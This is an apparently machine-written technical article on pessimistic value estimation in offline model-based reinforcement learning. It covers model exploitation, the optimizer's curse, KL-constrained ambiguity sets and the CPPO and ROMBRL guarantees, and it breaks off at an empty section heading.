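# Pessimistic value estimation over KL-constrained sets of learned environment models

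## Learned environment models and why policies exploit their errors

Pessimistic value estimation is a technique in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program (the agent) learns to choose actions that earn a high total reward. Many agents first learn a model of their environment from recorded data and then plan inside it, because simulated practice costs less than practice with a real robot or a real patient. The learned model is always somewhat wrong, and planning tends to favour actions whose results the model overestimates. A pessimistic agent guards against this by scoring each plan by the lowest total reward it gets under any model in a set close to the learned one.

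### Decision processes and fitted models

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) defines it by a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities, a reward function and a discount factor. At each step the agent observes the state s, takes an action a and receives a reward r(s, a) between 0 and 1. The environment then moves to a next state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a). "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the current state and action.

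A policy, written π, is a rule that gives each state a probability distribution over actions. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less, so that a reward t steps ahead counts γᵗ times its face value. The value of a policy is its expected discounted total, or expected return:

V^π(P) = E[ r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + … ]

We write V^π(P) as a function of P because the same policy has different values under different transition probabilities. No policy's value can exceed 1/(1−γ). This number is also the effective horizon, roughly the number of steps over which rewards still matter, which is 10 at γ = 0.9 and 100 at γ = 0.99.

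The agent does not know P and has to estimate it. A transition model (or world model) is any function that gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and action. The fitted model, P̂, is the one that makes the recorded data most likely. With few states, the agent can fit P̂ by counting. If a robot has pushed a door ten times and the door opened nine times, P̂ gives "open" a probability of 0.9. Camera images and joint angles produce too many states to count, so engineers train a neural network to maximize the probability of the recorded transitions. *When to Trust Your Model* (Janner, Fu and colleagues, 2019) did this for simulated hopping and walking robots.

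Fitted probabilities can be far from the true ones even when the fitting is done correctly. A door that opens with probability 0.7 on each push will open at least nine times in ten pushes about 15 per cent of the time.

In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns from a fixed dataset without further interaction with the environment. The standard motivating examples are clinical trials and autonomous vehicles, where new data are expensive or dangerous to collect. Chen and colleagues name two difficulties, distribution shift and limited coverage. The data come from older policies, so their distribution differs from the one the new policy will produce, and they may include few or no examples of some states and actions.

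### Choosing the highest of many noisy estimates

Model exploitation occurs when a policy scores well in a learned model because of the model's errors, but badly in the real environment. Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) describe an early example in *World Models*. They trained an agent entirely inside a learned model of a level of the video game Doom, where the player must dodge fireballs and scores one point per time step survived, up to 2,100. In early runs, the agent found ways of moving that kept the simulated monsters from firing or made fireballs vanish as they formed, which doesn't work in the real game.

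A cruder failure occurred in the same experiment when the model's randomness was turned almost off. The simulated monsters never fired, whatever the agent did. The agent survived an average of 2,086 steps in the model but only 193 in the game, where a random policy survived 210. With much more randomness in the model, the agent averaged 918 steps in the model and 1,092 in the game.

Ha and Schmidhuber called their discussion "Cheating the World Model". According to *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), researchers wrote about "model bias" and "compounding error" from at least the early 2010s, but "model exploitation" became the standard term only after the Doom paper and the one by Janner and colleagues. The 2026 paper also proposes a stricter definition, under which a model is exploitable if it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order from the real environment. It proves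 that, on broad classes of policies, nearly every imperfect model is exploitable in this sense.

An agent that picks the action with the highest estimated value tends to pick one whose value is overestimated, even if it isn't looking for loopholes. Suppose four actions are each worth 10, and the estimation errors are +2, −1, +0.5 and −1.5. The estimates are then 12, 9, 10.5 and 8.5. The errors average zero, but the agent takes the first action, expects 12 and gets 10. If the errors were drawn again, a different action might have the highest estimate, but its error would still tend to be positive.

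In symbols, E[max Xₐ] ≥ max E[Xₐ] for any set of random estimates Xₐ. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gave the effect its best-known name. Its illustration, reproduced in the reference entry *Optimizer's curse*, has three options that are all truly worth 0, with independent normal errors of standard deviation 1. The best-looking option appears to be worth 0.85 on average. This overestimate grows with the number of options, to about 1.54 for ten, 2.51 for a hundred and 3.24 for a thousand. A planner that searches through millions of action sequences is therefore prone to a large overestimate, though a smaller one than if the errors were independent, because the sequences share many of their errors.

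The inflation also spreads to earlier decisions in a plan. In an example from the survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), one action ends the episode with reward 0, while a second leads to a state offering many actions whose rewards average −0.1 with standard deviation 1. The first action is better. But if the agent has tried ten of the later actions once each, the best of them will appear to be worth about 1.44 on average, so the agent will usually choose the second action.

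Overestimation alone need not lead to a bad choice. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) considers several candidates measured with similar noise. On average, a fixed fraction of the winner's measured lead over the field is real and the rest is error, so picking the winner still helps, but by less than the measured lead. The choice can be bad when some options are measured much less accurately than others. Chen and colleagues take two options with true average rewards of 1 and 0, and a dataset that contains the good one N−1 times and the bad one once, with noise of standard deviation 1. They prove that choosing the option with the higher average loses at least 0.075 in expectation however large N becomes. As N grows, the expected loss approaches about 0.16, the probability that the single draw from the bad option exceeds 1. More data about the good option cannot remove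 this loss, because the error comes from the bad option, which the dataset contains only once.

Checking the model on held-out data does not reliably prevent policies from exploiting its errors either. In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) simulated the placement of refugees in cities, in a setting where no placement policy could beat random assignment. The usual method, which fits a model of employment and also uses a model to evaluate the optimised placements, produced estimated gains of around 60 per cent. They also construct examples in which a large false gain can appear even though the model is accurate on held-out data, the historical assignments are random, the model family contains the truth, and separate halves of the data are used for choosing and evaluating the policy. The cause is bias, which statisticians deliberately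 introduce when fitting a model to avoid overfitting. This bias can be small on the historical data but large on the different cases that a new policy produces.

### Errors over a long rollout

Small errors build up over a rollout, which is a simulated sequence of steps through a model. *WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which trains robot arms inside a video model, gives two reasons. The model takes its own previous output as its next input, so later predictions build on early mistakes. And as the policy improves, its actions drift away from those in the training data, which makes the model's predictions less reliable. If a model has an independent 1 per cent chance of a serious mistake at each step, a 100-step rollout has about a 37 per cent chance of containing none, and a 500-step rollout has less than a 1 per cent chance.

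The effect on value grows with the square of the effective horizon. Suppose that for every state and action the model puts at most a share δ of its probability on the wrong next states. One such misplacement can change the rest of the return by at most 1/(1−γ), the largest return there is. The chance to make it comes up at every step, and the discounted number of steps is again 1/(1−γ). Multiplying gives

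| V^π(P) − V^π(P̂) | ≤ γδ / (1−γ)²

The possible error is therefore about 100δ at γ = 0.9 and about 10,000δ at γ = 0.99, where a model with δ = 0.01 could be wrong by 99 on a scale that runs to 100. These are upper bounds, and real errors often partly cancel. But a planner chooses policies by their simulated value, which favours policies whose errors don't cancel.

Janner and colleagues used this reasoning to argue for short rollouts that start from real recorded states. On their hopping robot, the best schedule began with single-step rollouts and lengthened them to 15 steps during training. Their model was accurate enough for 200-step rollouts, but policies trained on those did worse. Rollouts of 500 steps were too inaccurate to learn from.

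### More optimisation and no chance to check

Further training in a fixed model makes the problem worse in two ways. It compares more candidates, which raises the expected error of the one selected, and it moves the policy away from the data. Janner and colleagues measured the second effect by fitting a model to data from one policy, optimising the policy further without refitting the model, and testing the model on each intermediate policy. The model's error rose steadily with distance from the original policy, but more slowly when the model had more data. More data therefore leaves more room to improve the policy, though not an unlimited amount.

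Current robot models have the same weakness. *GroundedDream* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that recorded demonstrations mostly show success, so a model trained on them has few examples of what happens after a mistake. On a standard set of simulated manipulation tasks, the paper's starting model made a failed action sequence look better than a successful one in about 29 per cent of comparisons. Extra training that compared whole rollouts with recorded ones reduced this to 15 per cent, which still leaves many errors for an optimiser to exploit.

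Policies do not always exploit model errors. Janner and colleagues found that, with short rollouts, returns in the model and in the environment were highly correlated on the hopping task, and that the model tended to underestimate real returns across their tasks. *Dream-MPC* (2026) reports only small differences between predicted and actual returns for a simulated two-link pendulum, and suggests this is likely because the agent uses a short prediction horizon and replans at every step. The agents in both studies kept receiving real observations.

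The usual remedy for model exploitation is to test the policy in the real world. The robotics review *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning; Lessons We've Learned* (2021) describes a loop in which engineers run the exploiting policy on the real system, add the results to the data and fit the model again. Jiang and colleagues do this once, collecting 1,000 of their 2,500 real trajectories with the improved policy. The policy's failures are especially useful data because they occur in the states where the model is wrong.

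An offline agent cannot take that step. The tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains that planning queries the model at the states the new policy would visit, which the data may not cover. If the model lets an agent pass through a maze wall, an example from *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026), no later observation will contradict it before deployment. *RENEW* proposes having people compare simulated sequences and mark the more realistic one. In the experiments, a program stood in for people, and 1,600 of these labels raised the accuracy of a model of small mazes from 87.6 to 97.2 per cent. The paper describes pessimism as the typical response, but objects that it gives up some of the generalisation that makes a learned model worth having.

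### Distance between models and the max-min objective

To be pessimistic about models near P̂, an agent needs a measure of "near". The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(P‖Q), is the average under P of log(P/Q). Take the door again, with P̂ giving "open" a probability of 0.9 and an alternative model P giving it 0.7:

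TV(P, P̂) = |0.7 − 0.9| = 0.2

KL(P‖P̂) = 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.9) + 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.1) ≈ 0.154

Swapping the arguments gives 0.116, so the order matters. The share δ of misplaced probability in the rollout bound is a total variation (TV) distance. The inequality 2·TV² ≤ KL, which Chen and colleagues list among their basic tools, means that a cap on the KL divergence also caps δ.

The ambiguity set contains every transition model whose KL divergence from P̂ is at most a chosen radius, ρ. For an environment with many states, the cap can apply to each state-action pair separately or to an average over the pairs in the data. A policy's pessimistic value is its lowest expected return over all models in the set, and the proposal is to choose the policy for which this is highest:

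π_pess = argmax_π  min { V^π(P) : KL(P‖P̂) ≤ ρ }

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* traces the idea of optimising the worst case over a set of transition models to 2005 work on robust Markov decision processes by Iyengar and by Nilim and El Ghaoui.

Suppose getting through the door earns a reward of 1 and a detour always earns 0.8. An agent that trusts P̂ expects 0.9 from the door and takes it. With ρ = 0.154, the lowest opening probability in the ambiguity set is about 0.7, so the door's pessimistic value is also about 0.7. The detour's value stays at 0.8 because P̂ gives it a single certain outcome, and any model that allowed another outcome would have infinite KL divergence from P̂. The pessimistic agent therefore takes the detour. If the door really does open nine times in ten, the agent earns 0.1 less per trip on average than it would by choosing the door.

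## The proof that worst-case values limit the damage

### Why a better fit does not remove the problem

A model is exploitable, in the sense of *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, if it and the real environment rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. Let P* be the true transition model, V*(π) the value of policy π under P*, and V̂(π) its value under the fitted model, P̂. The condition is then that some policies π and π′ have

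V*(π) > V*(π′)  but  V̂(π) < V̂(π′)

The main theorem applies to any set of policies that contains an open region, meaning at least one policy and every slightly altered version of it. On such a set, two models are either exploitable or rank all the policies identically, unless one of the models gives every policy the same value.

The proof compares the slopes of V* and V̂. If some small change to a policy raises V* and lowers V̂, the policies before and after it form a reversed pair. If no such change exists in the region, the two functions rise in the same directions throughout it. Because a policy's value is a ratio of polynomials in its action probabilities, two value functions that rise in the same directions on a small region do so everywhere, and so rank all policies alike. A model fitted to a finite dataset has practically no chance of ranking all policies as V* does.

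The result also holds when the agent is limited to policies whose value is within a fixed margin of the best, or to nearly deterministic policies. The theorem doesn't cover finite lists of policies, and the paper leaves open when such a list is safe.

Many reversals are too small to matter. The paper therefore also considers only those in which each model prefers its own favourite by more than a tolerance ε. These cannot occur if the effective horizon, 1/(1−γ), is at most

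H = ½ × [ 1 + ε + √( (1−ε)² + 4ε/δ ) ]

where δ is the largest total variation distance between the two models at any state-action pair. The paper's name for H is the safe horizon. With δ = 0.01 and ε = 1, it is 11 steps. Extending it to 101 steps at the same tolerance takes δ = 0.0001, so a horizon about ten times as long needs a model a hundred times as accurate.

A two-state example proves that any longer horizon can be unsafe. One state earns 1 at every step, and the other earns nothing and has no exit. Under the first model, action A always stays in the paying state and action B leaves it with probability 0.01. The second model swaps the two actions. At γ = 0.99, always choosing A is worth 100 under the first model and about 50 under the second. An agent that plans in the first model when the second is true loses about half of the available return, although no probability in its model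 is off by more than one percentage point.

The safe horizon gives an offline agent little protection, because δ is the largest error over all state-action pairs, including those missing from the data. The error at a missing pair could be as large as 1, which would make H only 1 + ε. The agent cannot remove the errors or bound them everywhere, so it needs a method that limits the harm they do.

### The pessimism argument

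In *Pessimistic Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning under Partial Coverage*, Uehara and Sun (2021) prove that worst-case values limit the damage. Their algorithm, constrained pessimistic policy optimization (CPPO), starts from a class of candidate models and finds the one that fits the data best. It then keeps every candidate close enough to that model and returns the policy with the highest worst-case value across the models it kept.

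Let L(π) be the pessimistic value of π. If the ambiguity set contains P*, then L(π) ≤ V*(π) for every policy π, because the lowest value over a set cannot exceed the value at any of its members.

Now let π_pess be the policy that maximises L, and let π_c be any comparator policy. The shortfall of π_pess against π_c satisfies

V*(π_c) − V*(π_pess)

= [ V*(π_c) − L(π_c) ] + [ L(π_c) − V*(π_pess) ]

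≤ [ V*(π_c) − L(π_c) ] + [ L(π_pess) − V*(π_pess) ]

≤ V*(π_c) − L(π_c)

The equality subtracts L(π_c) and adds it back. The first inequality replaces L(π_c) with L(π_pess), which is at least as large because π_pess maximizes L. The second inequality drops the last bracket, which is zero or negative because L never exceeds V*. The remaining term is the error in evaluating the comparator, the amount by which its pessimistic value falls below its true value.

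No other policy appears in that result. The agent may have compared millions of policies, and the models may be badly wrong about most of them. But the pessimistic value never exceeds a policy's true value, so the agent cannot choose a bad policy because it overestimated that policy's value.

The last step fails for an agent that plans in P̂ alone. Let π_fit be the policy with the highest value in P̂. The same reasoning gives

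V*(π_c) − V*(π_fit) ≤ [ V*(π_c) − V̂(π_c) ] + [ V̂(π_fit) − V*(π_fit) ]

and goes no further. The last bracket is the fitted model's overestimate of the policy the agent chose. Nothing forces it to be zero or negative, and the optimizer's curse tends to make it positive. To bound it, the model would have to be accurate wherever π_fit goes, and π_fit could turn out to be almost any policy. According to Uehara and Sun, earlier guarantees for general model classes therefore required data that cover every policy.

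The door example from the previous section shows the difference. Suppose the door really opens 75 per cent of the time, not 90 per cent as in P̂. An agent that trusts P̂ takes the door, expects 0.9 and averages 0.75, which is 0.05 less than the detour would earn. The overestimate of 0.15 is the bracket that doesn't drop out. The pessimistic agent values the door at 0.7 and the detour at 0.8, so it takes the detour. If the door does open 90 per cent of the time, the agent earns 0.1 less on average by taking the detour, which is within the limit of 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2 that the argument guarantees.

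The argument requires only that L never exceeds the true value and that the agent maximises it, so other lower bounds would also work. For example, the agent could subtract from each reward a penalty large enough to cover the model's error at that state and action, but it would then need a valid error bound for every state-action pair. Some linear and Gaussian-process models provide these bounds as a by-product of fitting, but most models do not. CPPO needs only a bound on the average error over the data.

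### Coverage and the CPPO theorems

The remaining term, V*(π_c) − L(π_c), is small if every model in the ambiguity set is accurate where the comparator goes. The data only ensure that these models are accurate where the data are. Uehara and Sun connect the two with a coverage coefficient:

C(π_c) = max over candidate models P of  E_c[ TV(P, P*)² ] / E_μ[ TV(P, P*)² ]

E_c averages over the state-action pairs that the comparator visits in the real environment, and E_μ averages over the data distribution μ. If C is 10, no candidate's mean squared error on the comparator's state-action pairs is more than ten times its mean squared error under μ.

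C is at most the largest ratio of how often the comparator visits a pair to how often that pair appears in the data. It equals that ratio when the model stores separate probabilities for every pair. In that case, C is at least 10 if a pair makes up 5 per cent of the comparator's steps but only 0.5 per cent of the data, and it is infinite if the comparator visits a pair that never appears in the data.

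C can be much smaller when the candidates share structure. Suppose the candidate models of a wheeled robot differ only in a friction constant, and each model uses the same constant in every room. A candidate with the wrong friction makes similar errors in every room, so data from one room can rule it out for all of them. C is then close to 1 even for a comparator that drives through rooms the robot has never entered. Uehara and Sun prove similar results for several families of structured models. For linear models, for instance, the data need to cover only the directions in feature space that the comparator uses.

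CPPO comes in two versions with different ambiguity sets. The total-variation version keeps each candidate P for which the average of TV(P̂, P)² over the data is at most a threshold ξ. The likelihood-ratio version keeps each candidate whose average log-likelihood on the data is within ζ of the best. This is usually easier to compute, since it only requires the probability that each model gives to the recorded transitions. For m candidate models, N recorded transitions and an allowed failure probability α, both thresholds have the form

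c₁ ln(c₂m/α) / N

where c₁ and c₂ are constants that the paper does not specify. If P* is among the candidates, then with probability at least 1 − α both versions satisfy

V*(π_c) − V*(π_pess) ≤ c₃/(1−γ)² × √( C(π_c) ln(c₂m/α) / N )

For the total-variation version, the proof first shows that the maximum-likelihood fit is close to P*. The average of TV(P̂, P*)² is of order ln(m/α)/N, so a threshold of that size keeps P* in the set. Every other model in the set is close to P̂ and therefore also close to P*. The proof then applies a version of the rollout bound that averages the model's error over the comparator's path:

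V*(π_c) − V^π_c(P) ≤ E_c[ TV(P, P*) ] / (1−γ)² ≤ √( C(π_c) E_μ[ TV(P, P*)² ] ) / (1−γ)²

This holds for every P in the set, including the worst one, so it bounds V*(π_c) − L(π_c).

The guarantee covers all comparators at once, so none has to be named beforehand. This includes comparators that choose actions using the whole history of an episode. If the data cover the best policy poorly, the agent still competes with any slightly worse policy that they cover well.

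For an infinite class, Uehara and Sun replace m with a bracketing number, the number of narrow bands of functions needed to cover the class. For a model that stores separate probabilities for S states and A actions, the logarithm becomes a term of order S²A ln(NSA/α), so the amount of data required grows quickly with the number of states.

Setting the unspecified constants to 1 gives a rough idea of the bound's size. With a million candidate models, a million transitions, α = 0.05, C = 10 and γ = 0.9, the bound is about 1.3, and the largest possible shortfall is 10. At γ = 0.99 the bound is about 130, which guarantees nothing because the shortfall can't exceed 100. Lowering that bound to 10 would take about 170 million transitions. The theorem shows how the shortfall depends on data and coverage, but it rarely gives a useful number for a particular long-horizon task.

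### The KL version and its slower rate

In *Policy-Driven World Model Adaptation for Robust Offline Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) prove a similar theorem for a KL ambiguity set, which contains every model P for which KL(P̂‖P), averaged over the data, is at most ρ. The theorem concerns an exact solution of the max-min problem, whereas their algorithm, ROMBRL, trains a neural-network model against the policy.

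This KL divergence has its arguments in the opposite order from the one in the door example, which matters for outcomes missing from the data. A cap on KL(P‖P̂) excluded every model in which the detour can fail, but KL(P̂‖P) is finite for such a model. If the cap applies to the detour alone, ρ = 0.154 allows models in which the detour fails up to 14 per cent of the time. The set can therefore still contain P* when the data lack a possible outcome.

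Suppose P* is in the set with probability at least 1 − α/2. Then for any comparator, with probability at least 1 − α,

V*(π_c) − V*(π_pess) ≤ √C(π_c)/(1−γ)² × √( 4ρ + c[ √(ln(2k/α)/N) + ln(2k/α)/N ] )

where k is the number of models in the ambiguity set, c is a constant and C is Uehara and Sun's coverage coefficient. The 4ρ arises because P* and every other model in the set are each within ρ of P̂. The other terms allow for the difference between the recorded data and the distribution that produced them.

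One of those terms contains a square root inside a square root, so it shrinks only as N^(−1/4). This term dominates when N is large, even if ρ shrinks roughly as 1/N, as it does in the choices the paper derives.

| Ambiguity set | Condition for including a model P | Slowest term in the bound | Data needed to halve that term |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPPO, total variation | average TV(P̂, P)² at most ξ | N^(−1/2) | 4 times as much |
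| CPPO, likelihood ratio | average log-likelihood within ζ of the best | N^(−1/2) | 4 times as much |
| ROMBRL, KL divergence | average KL(P̂‖P) at most ρ | N^(−1/4) | 16 times as much |

If k is also a million in the earlier example with γ = 0.9, this term alone makes the bound about 20, which is twice the highest possible return, whereas CPPO's bound was 1.3.

The difference comes from the step in both proofs that relates a model's average squared error on the dataset to its average over μ. Bernstein's inequality limits the gap between these averages to about √(variance × ln(m/α)/N) + ln(m/α)/N. Chen, Xu and colleagues bound the variance by 1, which leaves a gap of order N^(−1/2) under the outer square root. Uehara and Sun bound it by a constant times the mean squared error over μ. For models in the set, that mean is of order 1/N, so the gap is too.

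The tighter step works just as well for a KL set, because it doesn't depend on how the set measures distance. It would replace the bound's large square root with one of order √(ρ + ln(m/α)/N). The N^(−1/4) rate is therefore no evidence that KL sets are less data-efficient than the others.

The count k also needs correcting. The proof adds up failure probabilities over the k models in the ambiguity set, but this is valid only if those models are fixed before seeing the data, and here the data determine which models are in the set. Replacing k with m, the total number of candidate models, repairs the proof and makes the logarithm somewhat larger.

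### A dispute over two lemmas

In a footnote, Chen, Xu and colleagues call the analysis of CPPO's likelihood-ratio version incorrect and single out Lemmas 6 and 7 in Uehara and Sun's appendix, but they give no reason. The charge is serious because the theorem for that version depends on both lemmas. Lemma 7 shows that P* is in the ambiguity set, and Lemma 6 shows that every model in the set is close to P*. The total-variation theorem does not use either lemma.

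Lemma 7 has a short proof when the class is finite. For any candidate P, the ratio P(s′ | s, a)/P*(s′ | s, a) at a recorded transition averages at most 1, because P* generates the next state. The product of these ratios over N independent transitions also averages at most 1, so it exceeds m/α with probability at most α/m. Summing over the m candidates, we find that the probability that any of them has a likelihood more than m/α times that of P* is at most α. So with probability at least 1 − α, the average log-likelihood of P* is within ln(m/α)/N of the best candidate's, and a threshold of that size keeps P* in the set.

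Lemma 7 extends this argument to infinite classes by covering the class with finitely many upper bounds. Its proof contains a slip, giving a failure probability of e × α (about 2.7α) instead of the stated α, but the unspecified constants in the theorem absorb the difference. A similar argument using the square root of the ratio gives the closeness in Lemma 6, again up to constants.

A later paper reaches the same two facts by another route. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Model-based RL as a Minimalist Approach to Horizon-Free and Second-Order Bounds*, analyse the likelihood-ratio version of CPPO using standard results on maximum likelihood, for both finite and infinite classes. Their setting has K recorded episodes of fixed length, with a total reward between 0 and 1 in each. They prove that

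V*(π_c) − V*(π_pess) ≤ O( √( C′σ² ln(m/α) / K ) + C′ ln(m/α) / K )

where σ² is the variance of the comparator's total reward and C′ is a different coverage coefficient. The main term shrinks as K^(−1/2), the same rate as in the disputed theorem. If the environment is deterministic, σ² is zero for the deterministic comparators they consider, and the shortfall shrinks as 1/K.

This bound also has no factor that grows with the length of an episode, whereas Uehara and Sun's grows with the square of the effective horizon. The improvement depends on the new coefficient, which compares the comparator's path with the recorded pairs instead of the distribution they were drawn from. Wang and colleagues state that their result does not hold with the original coefficient. The bound's constants are large. With a million candidates, α = 0.05 and C′ = 10, the second term in their proof by itself stays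 above a tenth of the maximum reward until there are about 740,000 recorded episodes.

Wen Sun is an author of both papers, so the second is not a fully independent check. It also doesn't show that Lemmas 6 and 7 are correct as worded, since it doesn't use them. But it supports the facts those lemmas were meant to establish, and the direct argument for the first fact is elementary. Unless someone identifies a specific error, there is good reason to accept the likelihood-ratio theorem up to its constants.

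### What the guarantee assumes

All of these theorems require the true model to be in the candidate class. For a neural network, some setting of the weights must reproduce the environment's probabilities exactly, which is unlikely for a camera-based model of a kitchen. If the true model is missing but the ambiguity set contains a model that gets every policy's value right to within κ, then L exceeds V* by at most κ, and the guarantee weakens by κ. Uehara and Sun acknowledge that researchers usually regard requiring the true model to be in the class as a stronger assumption than its counterpart for methods that learn values without a transition model.

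The guarantee also requires the true model to be in the ambiguity set, and whether it is depends on the threshold. If the door opened only 60 per cent of the time, a set that stopped at 70 per cent would exclude the true model, and the door's pessimistic value would be too high. A larger set is more likely to contain the true model, but it lowers L(π_c), which loosens the guarantee. Statistical results on the size of the set address this trade-off.

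The guarantee's usefulness depends on coverage. If every recorded policy was poor, the dataset may cover only poor comparators, and the theorem then guarantees only that the agent will match them. Engineers cannot calculate C from the dataset, because C is defined in terms of P*. Even a large dataset can have poor coverage. For example, a million transitions from a robot that always turns left contain no information about a comparator that turns right, unless the model's structure connects the two.

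Uehara and Sun also assume that the rewards are known. Chen, Xu and colleagues remove this assumption by making the reward part of the model. Uehara and Sun further assume that each recorded state-action pair is an independent draw from one distribution, but real logs consist of consecutive steps, often from several policies that changed over time. Wang and colleagues instead allow each recorded action to depend on everything that happened before it.

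Finally, the guarantee assumes an exact solution of the max-min problem. If the policy search stops at a policy whose pessimistic value is κ below the best, the guarantee weakens by κ. Errors in the search for the worst model are more dangerous, because missing the worst model makes the policy's estimated value too high, and an agent that compares many policies will tend to choose an overestimated one. This is a form of model exploitation in which the agent exploits failures of the search. The guarantee holds with a loss of κ only if the search comes within κ of the minimum for every policy the agent considers.

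Wang and colleagues state that the algorithms they study are not computationally tractable. Uehara and Sun point to planning methods for robust Markov decision processes, which are practical when there are few states, and leave the theory of approximate versions to future work.

The paper's second algorithm avoids the minimisation. It draws a random model from the Bayesian posterior, which weights each candidate by its prior probability and its fit to the data, improves the policy by one step in that model, and repeats. The sampled models agree where data are plentiful and differ elsewhere, so the policy has little chance to exploit the errors of any one of them. After T steps, the expected shortfall of the best policy found is at most a term similar to CPPO's plus one that shrinks as T^(−1/2). This bound is an average over environments drawn from the prior, so unlike CPPO's guarantee, it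 does not hold for each particular environment. The algorithm must also sample from the posterior, which is computationally hard for a large neural network.

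## The mathematics of the worst model in a KL ball

The guarantees for pessimism assume that the agent can find the worst model in the ambiguity set for every policy it considers. In an environment with few states, this can take little more computation than ordinary planning, depending on the ambiguity set. Researchers use the name "KL set" for two quite different ambiguity sets.

### Two sets with the same name

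The shared-budget set is the one that Chen, Xu and colleagues use in ROMBRL, in which every model P satisfies

average over the data of KL( P̂(·|s,a) ‖ P(·|s,a) ) ≤ ρ

Only the average counts, so a model can differ a lot from P̂ at one state-action pair if it stays close at the others.

The per-pair ball contains every P for which

KL( P(·|s,a) ‖ P̂(·|s,a) ) ≤ ρ at every pair (s,a)

*Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets* (Wang, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) uses this ball, which has the arguments of the divergence in the opposite order. Each state-action pair has its own limit, so a model cannot exceed the limit at one pair by being more accurate at others.

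The order of the arguments and the sharing of the budget are separate choices, and some papers combine them differently. Nilim and El Ghaoui, in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, set a separate limit for each state-action pair and consider both orders. They call a limit on KL(P̂‖P) a likelihood model and a limit on KL(P‖P̂) a relative entropy model. Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann (2026), in *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets*, call KL(P‖P̂) Kullback–Leibler and KL(P̂‖P) the Burg entropy. Readers therefore have to check the formula, because the name alone doesn't identify the set.

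### The shared budget as a likelihood limit

With finitely many states and no restriction on the model class, the shared-budget set is the same as CPPO's likelihood-ratio set. Suppose the data contain N transitions. Let n(s,a) be the number that start from the pair (s,a), and let n(s,a,s′) be the number of those that lead to s′. Because the class allows any probabilities, the maximum-likelihood fit equals the recorded frequencies:

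P̂(s′|s,a) = n(s,a,s′) / n(s,a)

The average log-likelihood of a model P is

ℓ(P) = (1/N) Σ n(s,a,s′) ln P(s′|s,a)

Subtracting this from ℓ(P̂), and writing each count n(s,a,s′) as n(s,a) P̂(s′|s,a), gives

ℓ(P̂) − ℓ(P) = Σ₍s,a₎ [n(s,a)/N] × Σₛ′ P̂(s′|s,a) ln[ P̂(s′|s,a) / P(s′|s,a) ]

The inner sum is KL(P̂‖P) at the pair (s,a), and n(s,a)/N is that pair's share of the data. The right-hand side is therefore the average divergence over the data. If L(P) is the probability that P gives to all the recorded transitions together, then

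average KL(P̂‖P) ≤ ρ  ⇔  ℓ(P) ≥ ℓ(P̂) − ρ  ⇔  L(P)/L(P̂) ≥ e^(−Nρ)

With 1,000 transitions and ρ = 0.01, the set contains every model whose likelihood is at least e^(−10) (about 1/22,000) times that of the best model.

This way of building a set predates its use with neural networks. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2010) proposed planning against a confidence region derived from a recorded history. In the slides *Robust and Data-Driven Markov Decision Processes*, Wiesemann defines such a region as all models whose total log-likelihood is within a constant δ of the maximum, so δ corresponds to Nρ. His likelihood also includes the old policy's action probabilities, but these are the same for every model and cancel.

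The identity can fail when the model class is restricted. Suppose a door opened on nine of ten recorded pushes, but the class contains only two models, with opening probabilities of 0.8 and 0.6. The 0.8 model fits better, so it is P̂. The 0.6 model has a divergence KL(P̂‖P) of 0.092, so a KL set with ρ = 0.1 includes it. But its average log-likelihood is 0.190 below that of P̂, so a likelihood set with the same threshold excludes it. Both numbers average the log-ratio of the two models' probabilities, but the divergence uses P̂'s opening probability of 0.8, while the likelihood gap uses the recorded frequency of 0.9. A neural network rarely reproduces the recorded frequencies exactly, so its two sets generally differ.

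### What the order of the arguments changes

A KL(P‖P̂) ball of any radius excludes models that give positive probability to a next state with zero probability under P̂. This restriction is called absolute continuity. *Distributionally Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that sets based on total variation or Wasserstein distance do not need it. A model in the KL ball can still give zero probability to a next state that has positive probability under P̂.

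Under KL(P̂‖P), a model can add unrecorded next states but cannot drop a recorded one, because the divergence would then be infinite. The radius limits how much probability all the unrecorded next states can receive together. If a model gives them a total of u and reduces every recorded probability by the same factor, 1 − u, then

KL(P̂‖P) = −ln(1 − u)

and any other way of reducing the recorded probabilities makes the divergence larger. The limit is therefore u ≤ 1 − e^(−ρ), which is about 9.5 per cent at ρ = 0.1. Under KL(P‖P̂) it is zero at every radius.

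A state-action pair that never appears in the data has zero weight in the shared budget. In the finite case, the set therefore places no constraint on that pair, and the worst model may send the agent from there to the worst state with certainty. This is harsh, but the data contain no evidence about where the pair leads.

The per-pair ball has a different difficulty at a pair missing from the data, because the recorded frequency is 0/0. The designer has to supply a default distribution, and using the same ρ everywhere treats this default as no less reliable than a frequency from a thousand observations. A neural network extrapolates its own default. With a shared budget, the network also constrains the prediction at the missing pair to some extent, because its weights are shared across pairs and changing that prediction a lot may spoil the predictions at recorded pairs.

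KL(P̂‖P) is therefore the more natural order for offline learning. If a robot has never recorded a fall, that is some evidence that falls are rare, but not proof that they are impossible. The order matters less for the common neural-network models that predict a Gaussian over next states, because a Gaussian gives every state a positive density, and the two divergences are equal between Gaussians with the same variances.

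### The worst model under KL(P‖P̂)

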